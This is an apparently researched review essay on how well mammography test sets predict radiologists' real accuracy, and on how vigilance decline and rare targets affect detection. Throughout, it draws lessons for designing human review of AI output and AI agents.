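In Australia, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well*, compared 20 radiologists' results on a 60-case test with two years of their clinical records. The share of cancers that a radiologist located correctly in the test correlated with sensitivity in practice, with a coefficient of 0.57. Specificity in the test was not significantly related to any measure from the records.

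Miglioretti and colleagues found much weaker correlations across all their test sets, 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither was clearly different from zero. However, they had deliberately varied the number of cancers in each set (15 or 30) and how hard the cancers were to see. The sensitivity correlation was 0.46 (interval 0.16 to 0.69) for the two sets with 15 cancers and harder cases, but close to zero for sets with 30 cancers.

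It makes sense that hard cases separate good readers from bad ones better, since almost everyone finds the obvious cancers. The benefit of having fewer cancers in a set is harder to explain, as Miglioretti and colleagues acknowledge, and may be partly luck. With cancer diagnoses as the standard, the sensitivity correlations for the five sets were −0.11, 0.19, 0.38, −0.51 and 0.44, each from only 11 to 20 radiologists. By a rough calculation, even if the sets were equally good, chance would scatter five such numbers this widely about one time in sixteen. Both sets with harder cases and 15 cancers gave positive correlations, but the set with harder cases and 30 cancers gave the correlation of −0.51.

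The largest comparison of test results with real practice comes from England's breast screening programme. Its readers regularly take a test called PERFORMS, made up of sets of 60 challenging cases. The comparison covered 452 readers who had results from at least five sets and records of real screening from 2013 to 2016. The correlation between test and real screening performance was 0.18 for the rate of detecting cancers, 0.15 for the rate of recalling women and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. With this many readers, each of these correlations is very unlikely to be due to chance.

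| Readers | Correlation for finding cancers | Correlation for passing or recalling women |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in Australia (Soh and colleagues, 2015) | 0.57 | None significant |
| 27 in Seattle (Rutter and Taplin) | Probably 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 83 in the United States (Miglioretti and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 452 in England | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The two larger studies found weaker relations than the strongest results in the smaller ones. This often happens when researchers examine several measures and emphasize the significant ones. With 20 readers, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so any significant result from a group that size will look at least moderate. The English figures deserve the most weight.

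### How much of the weakness is noise?

A low correlation can mean that the test measures the wrong skill, or that both measurements are so noisy that even a perfect relation would look weak. Estimates of sensitivity are especially noisy in screening because cancers are rare. The 58 radiologists for whom Miglioretti and colleagues could estimate sensitivity had seen an average of 26 cancers in three years of practice.

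The size of this problem depends on the reliability of each measurement, meaning the share of the variation between readers that reflects real differences between them:

reliability = (true spread)² ÷ [(true spread)² + (chance error)²]

"Spread" here is the standard deviation across readers. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in the test × reliability in practice)

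Using these formulas for sensitivity requires assuming how much readers truly differ, because nobody can observe that directly. The spreads below are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

- **In practice:** average sensitivity is 0.87, the assumed true spread is 0.06, and each reader sees 26 cancers. The squared chance error is 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.0044. The squared true spread is 0.0036. Reliability is 0.0036 ÷ 0.0080, or about 0.45.
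- **In the test:** average sensitivity is 0.78, the assumed true spread is 0.10, and there are 15 cancers. The squared chance error is 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.0114. The squared true spread is 0.0100. Reliability is 0.0100 ÷ 0.0214, or about 0.47.

If the true correlation were 1, the expected observed correlation would be √(0.45 × 0.47), or about 0.46. Miglioretti and colleagues found the same value with their hard sets containing few cancers. Taken at face value, this result means the test ranked readers as well as possible given the noise.

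The match is partly a coincidence. The ceiling would fall to about 0.33 if the true spread in the test were 0.06 rather than 0.10, and rise to about 0.66 if the spreads in both settings were 50% larger. The observed 0.46 also comes from the expert-panel standard, which adds some cases without cancer to the 15, and many of the practice records behind it covered one year rather than three. It was also the best result from several ways of grouping the sets. For all the sets together, dividing the observed 0.15 by a ceiling of 0.46 gives a true correlation of about 0.33. Dividing the ends of its interval by the same ceiling gives a range from −0.17 to 0.78, which is too wide to rule out much.

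Noise doesn't explain the result for sets with 30 cancers either. Doubling the number of cancers makes the test more reliable, which raises the ceiling on the correlation to 0.54 under the same assumptions, but the observed correlation fell.

Noise doesn't explain the weak results for specificity either, because cancer-free mammograms are plentiful. The average radiologist in that study had read 3,554 of them in practice, which leaves a chance error of about half a percentage point, and every test set contained at least 79. Given how widely readers differed in the study, noise would still allow a correlation above 0.9 between specificity in the test and in practice. Miglioretti and colleagues found 0.14 overall and no more than 0.28 in their best group of sets. Readers who raise few false alarms in a test often raise more than their colleagues at work, and vice versa. One likely reason is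 that each reader adjusts the threshold for flagging differently when no patient is involved.

The English figures fall in between. A reader with the minimum of 4,500 screens over three years would find about 35 cancers, and chance alone would give such readers' detection rates a standard deviation of about 1.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The actual standard deviation across all readers was 1.55. If everybody had read only the minimum, the reliability of the detection rate would be about 0.28, and noise in the practice records would by itself limit the correlation to about 0.53. Correcting the observed 0.18 for this gives roughly 0.34. Accounting for noise in the test and for regional differences in how common cancer is would raise that estimate a little, while accounting for the many readers who read more than the minimum would lower it. The true correlation is probably higher than 0.18, but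 it is far below 1.

Readers also disagree with their own earlier decisions. Soh and colleagues measured agreement between two readings of the same films on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is what unrelated decisions would give. Clinical and test decisions agreed at 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had the patient's earlier images. Experts who took the same test twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77. So most of the disagreement between the clinic and the test would probably have arisen between any two readings of the same films.

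More cases would raise the ceiling, but they arrive slowly in practice. Under the assumptions above, a ceiling of 0.9 requires about 150 cancers in the test and about 280 in practice. At 26 cancers every three years, a radiologist would need more than 30 years to see 280.

Oversight experiments have the same weakness. In Recchia and colleagues' longer experiment, each freelancer saw only about 12 wrong answers from the AI, too few to tell which freelancers are good at catching its mistakes.

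### Did the test come before the practice?

In most of these studies, the test did not come before the practice it was compared with. Rutter and Taplin compared their test with roughly the preceding four years of practice. Miglioretti and colleagues used the three years before the test for four of their five test sets. For the fifth they used a single year, which came after a training course for some radiologists and before it for others. The English tests and records cover roughly the same period.

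These correlations therefore measure how closely a test agrees with readers' recent performance. Using them to predict the next three years means assuming that readers' relative skill stays the same, which is part of what is in question. The studies also leave out anyone who quit the job before the test.

*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether a short test predicts later performance. It compared the cancer detection rate of each of 41 readers in New South Wales in the two years before their first test with their rate in the two years after it. Sensitivity in the test correlated with the change in detection rate (0.69). Specificity correlated negatively with the change (−0.53), so readers who raised more false alarms in the test tended to improve more. Overall accuracy, which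 combines the two, had almost no correlation with the change (0.07).

The 28 readers whose detection rate rose had a median sensitivity of 92.5% and a median specificity of 66.5% in the test. The 13 whose rate fell had medians of 85% and 83%. If we treat each pair of medians as one reader's scores, d' is about 1.9 for the first group and 2.0 for the second, so the groups were about equally good at telling cancers from normal cases. The criterion is about −0.5 for the first group and close to 0 for the second, which means the first group flagged cases more readily. That group went on to find more cancers, but it may also have recalled more healthy women, which a detection rate alone can't show.

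This result may not hold up elsewhere. Qenam and colleagues correlated test results with the change in detection rate, not with the later rate, so a reader could improve a lot and still be below average. The test also gave readers feedback and was meant to train them. Detection rates are also noisy. At the median workload of 3,784 screens a year, a reader finds about 44 cancers in two years, so chance typically shifts the difference between two such periods by about 12 cancers per 10,000 women. The median rate in the group that improved rose by only about 10 per 10,000. A correlation of 0.69 is surprisingly high for such a noisy measure, and other researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on the number.

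### What can a weak correlation still be used for?

A short test is a poor basis for choosing between two people. If test scores have a correlation of 0.18 with performance at work, and both follow bell curves, the person who does better on the test will also do better at work about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even with a correlation of 0.46, the figure is only 65%.

The test is more useful for decisions about many people at once. If the English programme hired only the top-scoring half of a large pool of readers, those readers would detect about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 women than the pool's average. That's a small gain for each reader, but across a national programme it might be worth a few hours of testing.

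The English scheme uses its test mainly to find readers who may be in difficulty. It marks readers as outliers if they score far below the main group, and suggests further training or a review of their practice. Of the 452 readers, 56 had been outliers at least once. In real screening, these 56 found an average of 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for everyone else. They recalled about as many women as the others, so recalling fewer women doesn't explain their lower detection rate.

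For a reader who sees 5,000 women a year, that gap means three or four fewer cancers detected, though a second reader will catch some of them. But the two groups overlap heavily. If you picked one outlier and one other reader at random, the outlier would have the lower detection rate about 63% of the time. Being an outlier is therefore enough reason to look more closely at someone's work, but not nearly enough to take them off the job. Test results are also available immediately, while clinical records may take years to show a problem.

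Another option is to measure accuracy during ordinary work, which avoids the artificial setting. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 Dutch radiologists added a suspicion score from −100 to 100 to each mammogram in their standard sessions between March and June 2019. The scores distinguished cancers well, with a randomly chosen cancer scoring higher than a randomly chosen cancer-free mammogram about 91% of the time. But the 40,829 screens included only 315 cancers, an average of 15 per radiologist, no more than in a small test set. In June 2024, five years after the radiologists had finished, the researchers obtained the follow-up data on who had cancer.

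## Does accuracy fall over hours of continuous reviewing?

People who watch for rare signals in a laboratory usually catch fewer as the minutes pass, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Radiologists who read one mammogram after another show a milder change. They become less likely to recall women for more tests, and some studies find that they miss slightly more cancers, while others find no increase.

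### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more blips as a watch went on, although they were well trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

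Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a clock whose hand moved in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. RAF observers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth had already found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. A laboratory session of under an hour is therefore usually long enough to observe a vigilance decrement.

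Mackworth recommended watches of no more than 30 minutes, and regulators still set similar limits. At European airports, a security officer may inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that this limit didn't come from research on X-ray images. An airport security expert told them that it probably came from vigilance research.

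### What makes the decline larger?

People who catch fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals (a lower d') or more reluctant to report them (a higher c). When psychologists began to separate the two in the early 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that observers became worse at telling signals from non-signals.

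Raja Parasuraman later showed that both could be right about different tasks. In one of his experiments, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some heard a series of tones and had to detect slightly louder ones, which required them to remember the usual loudness. Others heard bursts of noise and had to detect those containing a tone, so they could judge each sound by itself. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as would happen if people became more reluctant to report a target. But d', which measures how well people distinguish targets from other sounds, fell only among those who compared loudness from memory at the faster pace.

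J. E. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. In the great majority of conditions, people were worse at telling signals from non-signals at the end of the session than at the start. The average effect size was 0.73, meaning the drop was about three-quarters as large as the usual spread in people's scores.

A faster pace increased the drop most when people compared a physical quality, such as brightness or loudness, with a remembered standard. For these tasks, the predicted effect rose from near zero at about five events a minute to about 1.0 at 60 events a minute. When people compared letters, digits or other symbols from memory, a faster pace made the drop slightly smaller. This makes the drop hard to predict in code review, where the material is symbolic and the reviewer relies heavily on remembering the rest of the program.

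Results for complicated tasks are also mixed. In one study, people watched three displays at once, and their detection declined from the first signal. In another, people watched displays with 6 to 36 sources of signals and showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. In a third, people practised a task over hundreds of trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady.

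### A decline in discrimination can be an illusion

Many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms, so an observer who becomes more reluctant to report signals can appear to have become worse at telling them from non-signals. Suppose an observer's true discrimination (d') stays at 3 throughout a session, while their reluctance to report a signal (c) rises from 1 to 1.5. Their hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and their false-alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. If each half of the session contains only 50 non-signals, the researcher will probably record no false alarms in either half, and the drop in hits will then look like a drop in d'.

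The formula for d' doesn't work with a rate of exactly zero. A common fix is to enter half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 1% for both halves. The calculation then becomes:

First half: d' = z(0.69) − z(0.01) ≈ 0.50 + 2.33 = 2.83

Second half: d' = z(0.50) − z(0.01) ≈ 0 + 2.33 = 2.33

Discrimination seems to have dropped by half a point, though it hasn't changed. An oversight test with a few dozen sound outputs could show the same false drop.

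Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that this explains much of the apparent loss of discrimination in modern experiments. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw words for other animals, which drew enough false alarms to measure. Analysing only these two types of word, they found that people had become more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling the two apart. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also attribute the decline to reluctance.

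Other psychologists objected to Thomson's argument, and Klein and Feltmate think that rejecting every reported loss of discrimination goes too far. They also describe a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. During a lapse, an observer reports no signals and raises no false alarms, which standard calculations can mistake for a mixture of reluctance and poor discrimination. The difference matters for AI oversight because a reviewer who is too reluctant to flag outputs may respond to a warning or a change in incentives, but one who didn't read the output has no evidence to act on.

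### Too much work, too little, or the wrong kind?

Psychologists have two traditional explanations for the decrement, which almost contradict each other. The overload explanation is that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The underload explanation is that the task is so monotonous that attention wanders. An employer who believes in overload would slow the work down, while one who believes in underload might add variety or more to do.

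People who do vigilance tasks report a heavy mental workload on a standard questionnaire, even though the tasks look undemanding (Grier, 2003). This favours overload over boredom as the main cause of the decline in performance. The larger declines at fast event rates also point to overload, since boredom would probably make people do worst when little was happening.

In baggage and industrial inspection, people tend to become faster, catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. This is hard to explain by overload, because tired people who still tried equally hard would presumably slow down or make more mistakes of both kinds. Rubinstein proposed in 2020 that people are instead saving effort, by spending less time on each item and reporting fewer targets before their mental resources run out.

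People may also start a session expecting too many signals and then adjust to the real number. Part of what looks like fatigue would then be an effect of how often signals appear. Klein and Feltmate doubt that one explanation can account for all the evidence, which seems right given how much the tasks differ.

Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, attributes the decrement to the design of monitoring work rather than to a failure by the observer. He compares it to an iatrogenic disease, one that medical treatment causes. In his account, other people require the observer to keep watching a poorly designed display, and the observer responds by reducing effort, which Hancock considers appropriate under bad conditions. He thinks the designers of the work should fix the problem, ideally by creating work that doesn't require such monitoring.

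Radar crews showed the decrement on real patrols before Mackworth built his clock, so it doesn't exist only in laboratories. But those crews were also doing enforced monitoring, so their experience is compatible with Hancock's argument. His view implies that the decrement should be small or absent when people control their own work, as mammogram readers come fairly close to doing.

### A million women in England

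Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but only four had tested it in real work. Two of the four concerned radar. A brief wartime report found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes but omitted the number of participants, and a study of 16 air-defence operators found no decline.

Their own data came from a trial described in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014). In England, two experts independently examine each woman's mammograms. If both work through the list in the same order and both tire, the women at the end get two tired readers. In the trial, the second expert therefore read some lists in reverse, so that women near the end of one expert's list were near the start of the other's. This made no difference to the number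 of cancers found, but the typical list contained only 35 women.

Experts often went straight from one list to the next. The later analysis joined these lists into longer sessions and counted each expert's cases since the last break of at least 20 minutes. It covered 360 experts and 1,069,566 women. The table shows fitted values from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' supplementary tables for the first of the two experts.

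| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per case | Cancers detected per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds | 7.1 |
| 40 | 3.99% | 64.0 seconds | 7.0 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds | 6.8 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds | 6.4 |

By the 200th case, experts recalled 30% fewer women and spent 25% less time per case. Half of the speedup came within the first 20 cases. Sensitivity did not change significantly, even when the researchers counted cancers that appeared within three years of a normal result. Specificity rose, so overall accuracy increased.

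The central estimate in the last column falls by about 9%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%, so the fall could easily be chance. With a break defined as 10 minutes instead of 20, the estimate rises slightly. The English records rule out a collapse in cancer detection over a session, but not a modest decline.

A short break partly reversed the fall in recalls, and a longer one reversed more of it. Experts started with a recall rate of about 5% after a night away from the screen, and the average after any break of 20 minutes or more was about 4.7%. In English mammography, breaks seem to have mostly brought back false alarms, whereas in Mackworth's experiments they restored lost detections.

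### Could the women explain the change?

If the women at the top of each list were more likely to have suspicious-looking mammograms, recalls would fall as the expert moved down the list, even if the expert's judgment stayed the same. Researchers call this confounding, because the effect of time is mixed up with the effect of which women come first.

Having two experts read the same list in opposite orders separates the effect of position in the session from differences between the women. In a list of 35 women, the woman who is third for one expert is 33rd for the other. Recalls and reading times fell as the session went on for experts who read in either direction. If differences between the women had caused the fall in recalls, the expert who read backwards would have recalled more women as the session went on, so position in the session must have mattered.

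This check covers only the first 60 positions. For longer sessions, one has to assume that the women further along didn't differ in some new way, which seems reasonable because the lists had no medical order. (The screening service compiled them alphabetically by surname.)

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis for sessions of at least a given length, and recalls and reading times still fell. They did this because fast, confident experts might choose longer sessions and so contribute most of the late cases, which would make it look as if everyone sped up. The results also didn't change when they included cases read out of order, which experts might have put aside because they were difficult.

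The experts could stop whenever they liked. Someone who felt unable to concentrate could go home after 60 cases, so only experts who were willing to continue reached the 200th. The results therefore describe long sessions that experts chose, and accuracy might be lower if everyone had to read 200 cases.

### Three million readings in Norway

*Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. It treated a gap of at least 15 minutes between readings as the end of a batch. In this programme too, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and they discuss her case if either gives a suspicion score of 2 or more out of 5.

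Sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the 10th case to 82.4% at the 300th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 96.8%. The formulas for d' and c show what kind of change this was. At the 10th case:

d' = z(0.886) − z(0.052) ≈ 1.21 + 1.63 ≈ 2.83

c = −½ [z(0.886) + z(0.052)] ≈ −½ (1.21 − 1.63) ≈ 0.21

At the 300th case:

d' = z(0.824) − z(0.032) ≈ 0.93 + 1.85 ≈ 2.78

c = −½ [z(0.824) + z(0.032)] ≈ −½ (0.93 − 1.85) ≈ 0.46

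The same calculation for positions in between gives a steady drift:

| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 95.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists' discrimination (d') hardly changed, but their criterion, which measures reluctance to flag a case, more than doubled. If d' had stayed at 2.83 and only the criterion had changed, sensitivity at the 300th case would have been about 83.6%, so reluctance accounts for five of the 6.2 percentage points of sensitivity they lost. The small drop in d' is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Calculating it also requires treating all the radiologists as one reader, whose evidence for normal and abnormal cases follows two equally wide bell curves.

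Whether the change did harm depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. In 10,000 readings that include about 46 cancers, a radiologist with the accuracy measured at the 300th case would miss about three more cancers than one with the accuracy measured at the 10th, but would wrongly flag about 200 fewer women. A software company could face a similar choice between accepting a few more faulty changes and doing a lot of unnecessary rework.

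The Norwegian study counted a miss only if the other radiologist flagged the woman and further tests confirmed cancer. It left out cancers that both radiologists missed, including those found between screenings, so true sensitivity was lower throughout. This could also hide part of the decline. Both radiologists normally read the women's images in the same order, so if both became more reluctant to flag women late in a batch, they would miss more of the same cancers, and the figures would not include those misses.

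Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three cases in each batch from their main analysis because these contained far more detected cancers than later ones, 7.2 per 1,000 readings compared with 3.8 after position 66. They suspect that radiographers or the first radiologist sometimes warned the next reader about a suspicious case, and that the reader then read it straight away. With these cases included, sensitivity appears to fall from 93% in the first three positions to 84% after position 66, but much of that fall could come from the warnings.

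They had no reversed lists to check the rest against. The 300th position is also unusual, since only about 5% of batches contained more than 120 readings, and its estimate relies on a trend fitted across all positions.

### Do England and Norway disagree?

In both studies, experts sped up and recalled fewer healthy women as they read more cases. The results on missed cancers are compatible, although they appear to conflict. In Norway, sensitivity had fallen by about 4% of its starting value by the 200th case. The English confidence interval easily includes a decline that small, and a true decline of that size in England would probably not have reached statistical significance.

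Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest another explanation, that readers in both countries raised their threshold but English readers started with a lower one. If a reader recalls women with very faint signs, raising the threshold slightly mainly spares healthy women, but if the threshold is already high, raising it misses more cancers. This could be true, but individual Norwegian radiologists gave a positive score to almost 6% of women at the 10th case, a larger share than English experts recalled. The comparison is rough because a positive score in Norway leads to a discussion before any recall, and the women's risks and screening intervals also differ.

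Faster reading explains little of the Norwegian decline. Median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th, but Backmann and colleagues estimate that reading time accounted for only 17% of the drop in detected cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret both changes using a multiple-decision model, in which people decide separately when to stop searching and whether to flag what they see.

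### Airport baggage and the choice to stop

Buser and colleagues tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months. They let 22 security officers inspect X-ray images of cabin baggage for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired. Another 19 officers followed the usual 20-minute limit. All worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds per bag.

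The airport's software inserted images of prohibited items into pictures of real bags. These seeded errors let the researchers measure sensitivity during ordinary work. Sensitivity was 85.5% in the group with longer sessions and 85.7% in the group with shorter ones. Officers in the longer sessions reported no more distress and felt more engaged.

Within the longer sessions, sensitivity fell only when officers were viewing many images a minute. Only 15% of images met the study's definition of high load, so the decline had little effect on the overall average. At every level of load, officers became slightly faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search. This fits the idea that people save effort, and is the opposite of what we would expect if they were bored.

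An earlier study of airport records found a larger effect of pace. When officers analysed more than 5.4 images a minute, sensitivity fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. It remained stable at slower rates.

Choosing when to stop may have helped, but Buser and colleagues didn't compare chosen breaks with imposed ones at the same session length. Their officers worked for an average of 35 minutes, well short of the full hour, and their average ideal was about 32 minutes. Many sessions ended for external reasons, and officers recorded only 129 of 1,170 as ending early by choice. Differences between officers explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in sensitivity as time, workload, time of day and day of the study combined. An airport might gain more from helping its weakest officers than from adjusting everybody's breaks.

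### Which setting does AI review resemble?

Mackworth's observers couldn't control the pace, take a break when they wanted or look again at something they had missed. Mammogram readers can do all three, within the limits of their workload. Their decisions also affect a patient, so the usual laboratory effect is absent. AI review can resemble either setting, depending on how a company organises it.

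| Work | Who sets the pace? | Who chooses the breaks? | Can the person look again? | Real consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | Experimenter | Experimenter | No | No |
| English mammography | Reader, with a quota to meet | Reader | Yes | Yes |
| Baggage study, longer sessions | Officer, within 20 seconds a bag | Mostly the officer | Yes, until the decision | Yes |
| Reviewing finished code | Reviewer, under pressure from the queue | Usually the reviewer | Yes | Yes, often delayed |
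| Watching an AI agent act live | Agent | Depends on the shift | Only in a log, perhaps too late | Yes |

An engineer who reviews finished code has most of the advantages of a mammogram reader, because the change stays on the screen and the engineer can take a break partway through. Someone who must interrupt an AI agent before it does damage is closer to a radar observer. A command may run within seconds, and a log helps people investigate it afterward but doesn't undo it.

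The evidence suggests that being able to look again does more to keep accuracy from falling than real consequences do. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* reports that security officers in a simulated task, with no passengers at risk, maintained their performance for an hour with or without breaks. Early in the task, their readiness to flag items shifted, much as experts' readiness does in real screening. Broadbent had also concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when signals stay in view. The result from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contradicts only part of the laboratory research, although they present it as a failure of that research to predict clinical work.

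Code reviewers may nevertheless lose more accuracy than mammogram readers when they speed up, though screening records can't show whether they do. An expert can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an X-ray contains something abnormal, and this first impression guides the rest of the search. A subtle fault in a program may depend on two lines in different files, and a reviewer who skips one of them can't make up for it with a first impression. A 25% cut in reading time could therefore reduce discrimination as well as readiness to flag.

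Queue pressure is another reason for caution, since many respondents in Kerner's survey named review capacity as their main bottleneck. A reviewer with 30 changes waiting can slow down in theory, but may feel as rushed as a baggage officer with a line of passengers. The decline at high load in the airport studies is probably the closest warning for teams with such queues, although screening seven bags a minute is very different from reviewing seven code changes a day.

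If a short oversight test mispredicts reviewers' accuracy over the rest of the day, the error is therefore likely to be in the criterion (c), which measures how readily they flag cases. A test of ten cases would measure reviewers when they are most ready to flag. In Norway, sensitivity was six points higher at the 10th case than at the 300th, and specificity was two points lower, but d' was almost the same. Researchers who report d' and c separately have a better chance of predicting accuracy over the rest of the day than those who report only how many faults reviewers caught.

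### Hours are not months

All these declines and improvements took place within hours. Both screening studies restart the count after a break, so they average the tenth case of one session with the tenth case of another session months later. If every reader became a little less careful each month, sensitivity would fall at all positions together, and the curve from the first case to the last could keep the same shape. The Norwegian records cover seven years, but this analysis doesn't follow individual radiologists over that time.

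In the baggage study, sensitivity rose over four months in the group with longer sessions and showed no clear change in the group with the usual limit, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether the two groups really differed. Unlike most people who review AI output, the officers learned immediately whether they had caught each inserted image.

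## Do reviewers miss more when errors are rare?

Usually they do. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, even if they are rested and have unlimited time. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is a problem for oversight experiments because the advisers in them gave wrong answers 25% to 50% of the time, while a system that a company is willing to deploy may be wrong far less often.

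### Rare weapons in baggage

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used an artificial baggage-screening task to show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some misses in such experiments happen because someone who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row presses the same key again before finishing the search. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, explain that in easy searches, experimenters can remove the effect of rarity by letting people correct their last answer. This doesn't help in difficult searches, so the extra misses there must have another cause. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however,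 reports no extra misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. Judging an AI that knows more than the reviewer is probably difficult, so this result may not apply to it.

How often each type of target appears matters too. Players of Airport Scanner, a baggage-inspection game, found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different, so some of the gap could come from how hard each was to see. A code reviewer who finds ordinary bugs every week may still be badly prepared to spot a type of security hole that appears once in two years.

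### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) gave working radiologists the same cases at two prevalences of cancer. They chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave the patients invented names and record numbers, and added the cases to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital over nine months. Each case went to only one radiologist. This raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that an inserted case was out of place.

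Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 readers read all 100 cases in about three hours. This time they knew they were in a study, and half the cases had cancer. The d' and c in the table are calculated from the two error rates.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Test, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.37 | 1.79 |
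| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in missed cancers is too large to put down to chance, but the differences in false alarms and d' could be due to chance, since the clinical figures come from only 100 decisions. If d' had stayed at 1.79 and only the criterion had moved, the radiologists would have missed about 23% of the cancers in the clinic. On these estimates, greater reluctance to flag explains 11 of the 18 extra percentage points in the miss rate.

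Most of the cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were visible enough to detect. In the test, seven of the 15 missed cancers were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The clinic and the test differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder in the clinic, where the cases seem to be real patients. Other differences, such as interruptions and the pressure of a clinical queue, could still explain it. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be very hard to run. Radiologists would notice at once if 10% of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with a prevalence near 1% would need thousands of normal mammograms.

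The study does avoid the regression to the mean that spoiled several comparisons between test sets and old clinical records. Both sets of decisions were new readings, so the choice of cases can't explain why one set of decisions was better. The cause matters less to someone who wants to use a test to forecast misses at work, because the test understated them by more than half.

### Two thresholds

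A reader can miss a cancer by looking at it and dismissing it, or by ending the search before reaching it. The multiple-decision model, from Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, has a separate threshold for each. A search proceeds as follows:

1. The searcher's attention settles on one item, such as a bright patch on a mammogram or a function in a program.
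2. The searcher compares the evidence with a threshold for calling an item a target. If the evidence is strong enough, the searcher flags the case and the search is over.
3. If it isn't, attention moves to another item.
4. Meanwhile, a signal to give up builds. When it reaches the quitting threshold, the searcher passes the case.

When targets become rare, people demand stronger evidence at step 2 and give up sooner at step 4. Wolfe and Van Wert found that people's criterion and the time they took to answer "no target" varied with prevalence, but their d' and the time they took when they found a target did not. A single overall threshold couldn't account for these results. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports early quitting, since it found that people look at fewer objects in each bag as prevalence falls.

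The effects of the two changes multiply. If an engineer's search reaches 90% of the faults in a set of code changes and the engineer recognises 90% of those, sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If both figures drop to 70%, sensitivity drops to 49%.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the role of early quitting in searches of moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people at target prevalences of 10% and 50% and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, adjusting people's thresholds won't recover many of the missed targets.

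### How far should the threshold move?

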